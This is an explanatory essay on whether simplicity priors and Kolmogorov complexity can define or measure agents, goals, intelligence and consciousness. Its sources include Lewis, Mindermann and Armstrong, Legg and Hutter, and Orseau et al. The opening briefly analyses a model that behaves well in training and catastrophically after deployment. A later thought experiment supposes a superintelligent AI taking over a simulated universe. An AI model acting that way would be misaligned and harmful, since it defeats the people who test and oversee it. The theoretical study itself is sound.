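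Suppose a function f behaves well in training and catastrophically afterwards. We can build a prefix-free universal machine that outputs f on the programs 1, 01, 001 and so on, up to nine zeros followed by a 1. If a program starts with ten zeros, the machine runs the rest of it on an ordinary prefix-free universal machine. A random program then outputs f with probability at least 1 − 2^(−10), which leaves at most 2^(−10) for all other functions. If we exclude the functions that behave badly in training, the probability of catastrophe is still more than 99.9%. If f is instead a function that behaves well in training and is harmless afterwards, the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%. By using more zeros, we can bring this probability as close to one or zero as we like.

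A simplicity prior therefore gives no useful estimate of the risk until we have a reason for choosing one universal machine over another. One option is to choose a machine that reflects which functions a training process tends to learn. For example, if a type of neural network learns sine curves easily, sine curves should have short programs on that machine. The choice would depend on evidence about training, which is hard to obtain and may differ between types of network.

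## Whether being an agent with goals is a simple property

If we fix an ordinary universal machine with no special properties built in, the counting argument applies to minds and agents only if "mind" and "agent" have no short definition.

### Abundant and natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the philosopher David Lewis uses "property" in the same broad sense as the counting argument. He holds that properties in this sense are so abundant that we can specify only an infinitesimal minority of them in English.

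Sharing properties in this sense does not make things similar, because, as Lewis puts it, "Properties carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." Any two of our 2,047 machines agree on exactly half of the 2^2047 properties, whether their codes are almost identical or completely different.

Lewis therefore singles out a minority of natural properties, which account for the resemblances between things and for their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Likewise, being green is more natural than being "grue" (either green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before it).

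On Lewis's view, some properties are perfectly natural, and physics has the central role in finding them. One property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* quotes Lewis's examples of cats, pencils and puddles. Defining these takes a long chain of steps, but defining an arbitrary class would take a far longer one.

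In Lewis's terms, the dispute is about whether being a mind is a relatively natural property, with a definition much shorter than a list of all minds.

Lewis's measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with the perfectly natural properties as its vocabulary, and it has similar problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* points out that the ranking may depend on which ways of building complex predicates we allow, much as K depends on the universal machine. Theodore Sider worried that many properties we care about have only infinite definitions, which would make them all equally natural, though he was later more optimistic. Some philosophers reject the distinction between natural and unnatural properties as a projection of human concerns onto the world.

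A property can also have a short definition without being natural. The definition of "grue", for example, is only a little longer than that of "green". The reverse may also be possible. Dualists, who think the mind is not purely physical, may hold that consciousness is perfectly natural. "Conscious" would then need no definition in Lewis's vocabulary, but this would not help a program identify conscious machines from their code alone.

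How short a definition has to be depends on what we want it for. A neural network that could sort agents from everything else, with a billion weights of 16 bits each, would take up to 16 billion bits to write down, which is enormous for a definition. But the property table for machines with codes of up to 40 bits already has about 2.2 trillion bits, and any plausible mind has a code much longer than 40 bits. Being an agent can therefore be an exception to the counting argument without being simple in the everyday sense. A definition has to be far shorter to be probable under a simplicity prior, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability.

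If a definition of "agent" depends on what a machine would do on every possible input, it could have the same problem as "halts on every input", which has a short definition but a long table. A definition that depends only on the machine's first billion steps on a fixed, briefly describable set of inputs would not have this problem.

### Asking an AI in a simulated universe

We seem to recognise agents easily. A person who landed on an alien planet could probably pick out the most agent-like things there. But they would be using a human brain, and we don't know how to write what the brain does as a short program.

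One argument concludes that a short program for recognising agents exists even if nobody can write it:

1. Some universes have very simple laws and starting conditions, so a short program can simulate them.
2. If we run such a universe for long enough, it produces a superintelligent AI that takes it over.
3. The AI has to be good at recognising other agents in order to defeat or subvert them.
4. So a short program can recognise agents by simulating the universe and asking the AI.

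The universe could be Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. We might fill a board of 10^100 cells using a simple pseudorandom rule and run it for 10^200 steps. No one could carry out this computation, but K ignores running time, and both numbers have short descriptions.

Steps 2 and 3 are guesses, though not absurd ones. Step 4 has a bigger problem, because the program must also locate the AI, put the question in a form the AI understands, and interpret the answer.

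In this example, locating the AI takes fairly few bits. There are 10^300 combinations of a cell and a step, so about 997 bits can specify any one of them. In a universe with random events, specifying one history could take a bit or more per event.

Communicating with the AI may add much more to the length of our program. The AI might have no language, particularly if it has nobody to talk to, and no reason to answer us. If some arrangement of cells would get an answer, we could write it directly into the simulation, but then our program has to include that arrangement. The program also needs a translator that turns any candidate's code into something the AI can examine.

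A defender of the argument can reply that agents matter so much to the AI that it would have a short word for them. But a word can be short because everyone who uses it already knows what it means. To use the AI's word in our program, we would still have to specify the AI and connect the word to it. A concept also doesn't have to be simple just because an AI needs it. An AI needs to recognise only the agents it meets, and a method good enough for this might misclassify many other machines. The AI might also distinguish a dozen kinds of agent where we have one word, and an AI in another simple universe might count different machines as agents.

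We could instead try to define agents directly, as things that take part in game-like interactions. This only replaces one problem with another, because we would then need a program that recognises such interactions.

The argument applies equally to every other concept the AI can recognise, including cats and cappuccinos. If s is the length of the program that simulates the universe, finds the AI and handles the exchange, then each of these concepts can be described in s bits plus the length of the question. If such an AI exists and shares our concept of an agent, the argument gives good reason to think that being an agent has a short description compared with a full property table. But we have no idea whether s is a few thousand bits or many millions, so the argument does not show that being an agent is simple enough for a simplicity prior to favour it.

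### Simple specifications and complex outcomes

A specification can be much simpler than some of the things that meet it. If a program can check whether a string meets the specification, and at least one string does, we can try all strings in order and stop at the first one that passes. That string is therefore at most slightly more complex than the specification. For example, the four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The theorem is easy to state, but its known proofs are very complicated. A short program could still search through all possible proofs until it found one, so at least one proof has low Kolmogorov complexity.

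Other solutions can be as complex as we like. The equation sin x = 0 is simple, and its solutions are the whole-number multiples of π. When k has a million digits, kπ usually takes about 3.3 million bits to describe.

If an agent picks the best outcome from a finite set, we can find its choice by scoring every outcome. The complexity of the chosen outcome is then at most that of the set plus that of the agent's scoring rule, plus a constant. But although "a civilisation that conquers its galaxy" is a short specification, a full description of any actual civilisation that met it would have to include the countless details of its galaxy that it had adapted to.

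Complex values can also lead to a simple outcome. An alien might have all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger wish to fill the universe with identical units of pleasure. As long as this is impossible, the alien would behave much like a human. If it gained enough power, it would create a very uniform universe, even though its values are at least as complex as ours.

We can't tell whether being an agent is a simple property from how complex agents or their effects are. For example, the property of having a code longer than a million bits takes a few words to define, but nearly all the machines that have it are very complex.

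### Separating goals from planning

The closest formal result concerns an agent's goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) ask whether we can infer what people want from what they do, given that people are not fully rational. They use Kolmogorov complexity to formalise Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

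They describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, which gives the action the person takes in each situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

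Suppose that a student can study or watch television each evening. A week before an exam, she watches television, and on the day before it, she studies. We would probably say that she wants to study on both evenings but procrastinates. Here are five pairs that reproduce her behaviour, with the scores for television and studying in that order:

| Explanation | Scores a week before | Scores the day before | Planner |
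|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher score |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Watches television, then studies, whatever the scores |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower score |
| Procrastinating | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the lower score a week before and the higher score the day before |
| Procrastinating, reversed | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Takes the higher score a week before and the lower score the day before |

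The pairs make the same predictions but imply different ways to help her. If she procrastinates, we should encourage her to study a week before the exam. If she is fully rational, we should leave her alone. If the reversed explanation is right, she hates studying, and we should take away her books the day before.

More observations of her behaviour would not tell us which reward function she has. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that we already know her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and prove that every policy is still compatible with every reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows that policy. They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the difference between the most reward we could have achieved and the reward we did achieve. It implies that whatever we do on someone's behalf, our regret is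 at least half of the worst possible regret under at least one possible reward function.

### Why degenerate explanations are cheap

Simplicity need not favour the explanation of behaviour that we find reasonable. Mindermann and Armstrong show how to construct three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function from any policy with little added complexity.

The indifferent pair consists of a planner that always returns the person's policy, π, and a reward function that is always 0. The fully rational pair uses a reward function R_π, which is 1 for the action given by π and 0 for any other, with a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational pair reverses the signs of both, so its reward function gives −1 to the action given by π and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

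Applying the planner in the simplest pair compatible with the behaviour to that pair's reward function gives π, and a few fixed instructions then turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A similar step reverses the signs of any pair, so the complexities of a reasonable pair and its opposite also differ by at most c bits.

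This is a theorem about c-reasonable languages, which Mindermann and Armstrong define as languages in which these conversions never add more than c bits. The result therefore follows almost directly from the definition. The claim that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c is a judgement, though it seems a safe one, because the greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the result fails in a language tailored to the reasonable pair.

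If a simplicity prior gives a pair of complexity K a weight of 2^(−K), the simplest pair has at most 2^c times the weight of each degenerate pair, or 1,024 times if c is 10. So the prior could still strongly favour the reasonable pair, but only if that pair is among the simplest.

Penalising slow explanations does not remove the problem. An appendix to the 2017 preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* covers measures that add a program's running time, or its logarithm, to its length. The indifferent pair does well on these measures because it runs the policy directly. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for each action to find which one earns the reward. But if planners can read the reward function's code, a slightly longer planner can recognise code of the form "1 if π recommends this action", extract π and run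 it only once.

The appendix also considers requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out the three standard pairs, but we can build others by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the fully rational pair in the rest.

The result is awkward for Lewis, who used naturalness to explain how thoughts have determinate content. He thought that when two interpretations fit equally well in other respects, the more natural one was more eligible. If a shorter definition makes an interpretation more natural, degenerate interpretations of a person's wants may be as eligible as sensible ones.

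### Whether the reasonable explanation costs more

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the reasonable pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

They first argue that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. To describe this bias fully, a planner must specify how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. From the reasonable pair, we can calculate how far the person falls short of the ideal in every situation. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers. The first two imply no shortfall, and the anti-rational pair implies the same shortfall at every step.

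They also point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and between people, and that one person may answer differently when the questions are reordered. A reasonable pair therefore has to include many choices that the behaviour does not determine. Finally, thinkers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating wants from biases. Revealed preference theory in economics, which assumes that people want what they choose, is explicit but treats every mistake as a preference.

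The student example is a small case that supports the conjecture. Explaining her behavior as fully rational requires only the rule "study the day before an exam" and a greedy planner, while explaining it as procrastination requires both a statement of what she wants and a rule for when she gives in.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but they do not show that it is more complex than the simplest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is also extremely complex, and the shortest way to generate it may be to simulate a person's actual wants and biases. The degenerate pairs would then implicitly contain the reasonable pair, plus a few instructions, and would be slightly more complex than it. The theorem does not rule this out.

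Containing more information than the behaviour also doesn't make a pair more complex. Every program that generates the behaviour contains details that the behaviour leaves open, even the shortest one, whose length is by definition the behaviour's complexity.

Defenders of the conjecture state the information argument more precisely. We can compute both the behaviour and the biases from the reasonable pair, so the pair is at least as complex as the shortest program that produces both, up to a constant. It can be among the simplest pairs only if a short program can compute the biases from the shortest program for the behaviour. The defenders think this is unlikely because nobody has found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour.

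Thousands of years of failure to find a short method for identifying biases are weak evidence that none exists. Given the behaviour and its complexity, a short program could search for a shortest program that generates the behaviour, then read off any biases it contains. That search would be far beyond any real computer, so we would expect the same failure even if a short method exists.

A more serious doubt is whether the shortest program would contain anything labelled "wants" and "biases". Suppose, as an artificial example, that the student studies on weekdays when rested and at weekends when tired, and otherwise watches television. She might want to study on weekdays and act against her wishes when tired, or she might want to study when rested and act against her wishes at weekends. Both explanations use the same two facts, whether it is a weekday and whether she is tired. The shortest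 program for her behaviour may simply compare these facts without indicating which one concerns her wants. A real brain probably has many interacting parts, and people could disagree about which of them represent goals.

### The comparison with physics

If the argument against Occam's razor works for preferences, it might seem to work for physics too. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and degenerate combinations are just as easy to construct. The initial conditions could be a void, with a law that lists everything that happens, or they could be the complete history of the universe, with laws that do nothing. Physicists have not finished their search either, but most people still trust them to prefer simple theories.

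One reply is that physics is mainly about prediction. The corresponding task with a person is to predict their behaviour, and the theorem does not prevent simplicity from helping with that. The difficulty is in deciding which parts of the behaviour reflect what the person wants, even when we already know what they would do in every situation. In physics, less is left to decide once we can predict the results of all experiments, because experiments test what would happen under different conditions.

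This reply is not decisive, because physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened under different circumstances. To do that, they need the right division between laws and initial conditions, even if they have a complete record of actual events.

The comparison with physics is weaker for reversed signs. If we negated a quantity throughout a physical theory and changed the equations to compensate, either version would do, but we want to know the sign of a preference. The simplest pair might have a description a few bits shorter than its opposite's, because the opposite needs two negations. However, a language whose basic operation is to find the lowest score could reverse that advantage for some pairs.

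What people say about themselves is another possible source of evidence. If the student says "I should be studying", the explanation that she is procrastinating looks much better. But speaking is also behaviour, and an indifferent planner can produce the same sentence. Her statement is evidence only if we assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative. They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Adding a few such assumptions might be enough. They describe one attempt to learn people's biases as promising. It starts from a planner that is rational apart from random errors and adjusts it to fit people's behaviour.

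### From having goals to being an agent

The same constructions limit how we can define an agent. For every machine, some planner and reward function reproduce its behaviour, so having such a pair does not distinguish agents from other machines. Requiring the planner to be rational does not help. A machine that always does nothing is perfectly rational if the reward is 1 for doing nothing, and the reward function R_π likewise makes any other behaviour perfectly rational. Requiring only a simple reward function also fails, because the indifferent pair's reward function is always 0.

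A useful definition therefore has to restrict the planner and the reward function together. For instance, we could fix one capable planner and require it to reproduce the behaviour from a reward function much simpler than the behaviour. The behaviour's complexity is at most the sum of the planner's and the reward function's, plus a constant, so the reward function can be simpler than the behaviour by at most the planner's complexity plus a constant. If the planner takes 10,000 bits, including its information about the environment, then behaviour with a complexity of a million bits requires a reward function of roughly 990,000 bits or more.

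## Scores of intelligence, agency and consciousness that use complexity

Complexity can help to measure minds when we apply it to something other than a machine's code. Researchers have measured the complexity of the environments in which an agent succeeds, of rival explanations for its behaviour, and of a brain's response to a magnetic pulse. The counting argument limits how many properties a score can determine, but it does not refute these scores, because each needs to determine only one. Their main weaknesses are that they depend on the choice of description language and may not work for machines very unlike the systems on which people have tested them.

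### Success in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be anything that a program can simulate, such as a maze or a game of chess, and it can respond at random. Its rewards must add up to no more than a fixed limit, which we can set at 1.

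There are infinitely many such environments, so we cannot give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, or more exactly of its index on a list of all environments. Legg and Hutter use the prefix-free version of K, which keeps the sum of the weights, and therefore the score, from exceeding 1.

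Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25 and agent B scores about 0.156. A comes out ahead although B succeeds in twice as many environments.

The formula does not include the complexity of the agent's own code, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one is a short program and the other a huge look-up table. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table, with a stored reply to everything a person might type, as an example of a machine that seems intelligent but is not. Legg and Hutter answer that they care only about how well a machine performs. Consciousness matters to them only if it affects performance, so a high score would not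 show that a machine has experiences.

### Why simple environments count for more

The weights express Occam's razor. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but gives 58 for the fifth. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want their score to reward agents that reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

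Some environments have to count for more than others, though. If every possible pattern of rewards were equally likely, an agent could learn nothing about future rewards from past ones, and no agent could do better on average than any other. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. Legg and Hutter point out that these theorems do not apply to their score, because its weights are unequal.

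A complex environment need not be difficult, since it might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because an agent that follows Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses about its environment, whether or not that environment is easy to exploit.

The resulting ranking of simple agents looks sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic learner that records which action has worked best after each observation should score higher, since it can exploit regularities in many environments. A learner that remembers its last two actions does better still, because it can succeed in an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between two actions, which the basic learner can't.

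Planning ahead also helps. On a playground slide, for example, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. Once at the top, it slides down and earns sixteen times the reward for resting one step. The agent climbs if it looks two steps ahead, but prefers to rest if it looks only one step ahead.

We cannot calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. By Rice's theorem, we also cannot decide for every program whether it would score above a given threshold. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it. For example, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and replacing K with a measure that takes running time into account.

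José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which is older, does something similar with sequences of letters. As Legg and Hutter describe it, the problem "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and the answer m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and the answer g. The second sequence interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. Every problem has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the right answer less sensitive to the choice of universal machine. Hernández-Orallo has tried the test on people, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main objection is that people taking the test only continue or complete patterns and never act in an environment that responds.

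### Agents that change places

The weights depend on the universal machine. Suppose a different machine gives the three environments complexities of 5, 3 and 2. Agent A now scores about 0.031 and agent B scores 0.375, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed and no complexity has changed by more than three bits. If an environment's complexity differs by c bits between two universal machines, its weight differs by a factor of 2^c, and the constants in the invariance theorem can easily be hundreds of bits.

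Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the universal machine can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the universal machines are simple, and they report that natural choices of machine made little difference to their ranking of simple agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be when nothing restricts the choice. AIXI is a theoretical agent that averages over all environments with the weights above and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It therefore has the highest possible score under its own universal machine, although no program can run it.

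A scale that puts AIXI near the bottom is easy to build. It relies on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the scale uses a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for the ordinary mixture of environments, AIXI scores at most 0.001. Any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

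Leike and Hutter also show that any computable way of acting, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like. They design an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its rewards are zero from then on. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

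If ε is 0.01, the threatening environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. An agent that breaks the rule can gain reward only in the remaining 1% of cases, so its expected reward is below 0.01. Doing nothing is better whenever its expected reward is higher than that. An agent that does nothing never learns whether the threat is real, because both possibilities produce identical observations until it breaks the rule. With a small enough ε, doing nothing therefore scores almost as much as the best agent under these weights.

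The same trick can make AIXI itself score near the minimum under ordinary weights. If we replace "do nothing" with a policy that scores that low, an AIXI built on the new machine will follow it. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, AIXI could stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

Pure prediction depends less on the choice of universal machine. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, because the data arrive whatever the method predicts. But an agent's actions affect what it sees, so a bad prior can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

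Requiring short interpreters does not exclude these machines. With ε at 0.001, the tailored machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the tailored machine's programs, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, plus a constant number of bits, and the policy "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one.

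They also prove that there is no ranking without weights. For any two agents that act differently at some point, we can construct an environment that leads them to that point, then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second none. So no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. The learner with the longer memory therefore can't beat the basic learner in every environment, and its higher score relies on the view that the environments where it does better deserve more weight.

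These results mean that a claim that one agent is "more intelligent" than another is incomplete until we name the universal machine. The score can still be useful if we fix a universal machine, or a set of test environments, and can defend that choice.

### Simple descriptions and useful rules

Simple theories tend to predict well, which is puzzling if complexity depends so much on language. To explain this, Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of a rule's form, or how we write it down, while whether the rule works in new cases depends on its function, or what it allows and forbids.

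Bennett starts with a set of possible states of the world. Any set of these states is a fact, which is true in the states it contains. A vocabulary is a chosen set of facts, and a statement combines facts from the vocabulary that can be true together. The complexity of a statement is the number of facts it contains, and a rule is as complex as the simplest statement that expresses it.

Suppose there are four states. Fact a is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact b is true in states 1, 3 and 4. If the vocabulary contains only these two facts, the rule that allows only states 1 and 4 has a complexity of 2, because we need both facts to write it as "a and b". If we add a fact c that is true only in states 1 and 4, the same rule has a complexity of 1. If the vocabulary has a fact for every set of states, a single fact can express any rule, so all rules are equally simple. Bennett infers that there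 is no objective notion of complexity.

Bennett counts facts, and counting bits gives a slightly different result. Four states form 16 possible sets, so naming one set takes four bits. For n states it takes n bits, as many as a full table with one yes/no entry per state. With the complete vocabulary, every rule takes the same number of bits, so complexity still gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

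Bennett holds that weakness helps a rule generalise. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that contain all its facts, including the statement itself. In the two-fact vocabulary, "a" has weakness 2, because both "a" and "a and b" contain fact a, while "a and b" has weakness 1. Here the shorter rule is also the weaker one. In Bennett's earlier experiments, choosing weak rules instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

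Bennett proves that a finite vocabulary can make weak rules short, as this one does. He argues plausibly, but without proof, that real vocabularies tend to do so because people design their languages for the tasks they need, and because natural selection favours organisms that represent widely useful rules compactly. His proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that every task is equally likely, which anyone who shares Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments would dispute.

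If Bennett is right, a complexity-weighted score could still rank agents usefully if complexity is measured in a language that suits our world. The score would work because the language fits the tasks, and it might rank the agents differently in a language that suited another world.

### Goals or mechanical reactions

The previous definition of an agent failed because, for every machine, some planner and reward function can reproduce its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask the more modest question of whether goals explain a system's behaviour better than mechanical reactions do.

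The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between explaining a system by its physical workings and treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas if we said the stone wanted to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it took that path. For the neural network that chose moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description "heat when the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

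Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done to its next action. An agent is a goal combined with a planner that usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes makes a mistake. Each explanation assigns a probability to the actions we observed. For devices, we average this probability over all the rules under consideration, and for agents over all the goals. If M_d and M_g are the two averages and we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

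P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

We can also express a probability as a description length. Behaviour that has probability 2^(−n) under an explanation takes about n bits to describe using that explanation, so the better explanation gives the shorter description.

The number of rules is not an obstacle here, because the calculation compares two descriptions of the behaviour itself. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of an agent relative, since the answer depends on the observer's prior beliefs and background knowledge. They do not claim to find an objective boundary around agents.

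They tested it on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle responds only to its last action and to the kind of cell in front of it. There are four actions and six kinds of cell, which makes 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, rules without randomness. As an agent, it has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. The experimenters chose the paths themselves. Here are the results, with the lengths converted into bits:

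| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device |

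The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path to the blue balloon favours one by about 98,000 to 1, even though the triangle wastes 30 steps, because a system that only reacts to the cell in front of it would be unlikely to reach that balloon.

The 44-bit agent explanation of the triangle that changes its mind allows the goal to change occasionally. If the goal must stay fixed, the agent explanation takes 133 bits and the device explanation is shorter. Whether we classify something as an agent can therefore depend on what we allow agents to do.

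Neither explanation of the random path is any good. A choice between four directions takes two bits, so listing all 100 steps would take 200 bits without explaining anything. The method still puts the probability of a device at 92%, because it considers only these two explanations.

The list of goals matters just as much. "Avoid walls" and "run in circles" are not among the four goals, so the agent explanation was unlikely to do well on those two paths. Orseau and colleagues say that wall-following stops looking like agency once we see how simple the reactive rule is. But the experiment does not compare that rule with an equally simple goal of avoiding walls.

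A different problem arises if we expand the list to include every computable device and every computable reward function, giving shorter ones more weight. We can turn any agent into a device by writing out its planner and adding its goal. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of the planner, however long we watch. The agent explanation has an advantage because we count the planner's length for devices but not for agents. We can also turn any device into an agent by adding a few instructions that define a reward of 1 for whatever the device does.

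With these universal lists, whether a system is classed as an agent depends on how many bits the planner and those few instructions take, and therefore on the choice of universal machine. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones, so that a device that imitates a planner is heavily penalised. Almost everything may then look like an agent, so they propose doubling the length penalty on each goal to compensate. This may be a reasonable correction, but the factor of two does not follow from the theory. They also leave open whether their classifications match people's judgments.

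### Compressing a brain's response

The perturbational complexity index is a physical measurement designed to detect consciousness in people who cannot speak or move. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced it in 2013 in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. According to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, severe brain injuries can cut off both the senses and the muscles, so a conscious patient may be unable to hear a command or obey it. The index avoids both problems because it relies on stimulating the brain directly.

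A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull and activates a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical activity that follows. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, which used 62 electrodes, describes three steps:

1. Record the activity for 300 milliseconds after the pulse.
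2. Estimate where in the cortex the activity came from, and use a statistical test to find out which responses the pulse caused. Enter a 1 in a table for each place and moment with a significant response, and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Compress the table with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, and adjust the result to a standard scale.

The algorithm divides a string into pieces and counts them. A stretch that continues an earlier pattern counts as one piece, however long it is. A string of sixteen zeros has two pieces, sixteen digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have three, and 0001101001000101 has six. The count is computable, unlike K, but it detects only some kinds of pattern.

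A table with very few 1s is easy to compress just because it is nearly empty. Researchers correct for this by dividing by the table's entropy, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes, so that the index compares the table with a random one that has the same proportion of 1s. They usually stimulate several places and keep the highest value.

The value is low when the response stays near the coil and dies out, or when it spreads across the cortex in a uniform wave, because the table is repetitive in both cases. A high value is possible only if the pulse affects many areas and those areas respond differently from one another.

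### Tests on patients

The main clinical question is how to tell patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also known as the vegetative state, from minimally conscious patients. Vegetative patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show definite but inconsistent signs, such as following an object with their eyes. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* quotes score ranges from Casali and colleagues of 0.19 to 0.31 for vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious patients. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, researchers generally take a value below 0.31 as a sign of unconsciousness.

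*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested the index on a new sample of 24 patients with severe brain injuries. It used a cut-off that earlier work had validated on a benchmark population, so the new patients had no influence on it:

| Diagnosis from behaviour | Patients | Above the cut-off | At or below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 12 | 11 | 1 |
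| Unresponsive | 11 | 4 | 7 |

The remaining patient had already emerged from the minimally conscious state. The index detected 92% of the minimally conscious patients, more than a visual assessment of their resting brain activity did. Because there were only twelve patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to almost 100%.

The four unresponsive patients above the cut-off may be conscious but unable to show it, which is the condition the index is meant to detect, or the index may be wrong about them. We cannot tell which from their behaviour, because they do not respond. The evidence for the index comes from people whose state is known by other means, so trusting it for these patients requires assuming that injured brains work in the same way.

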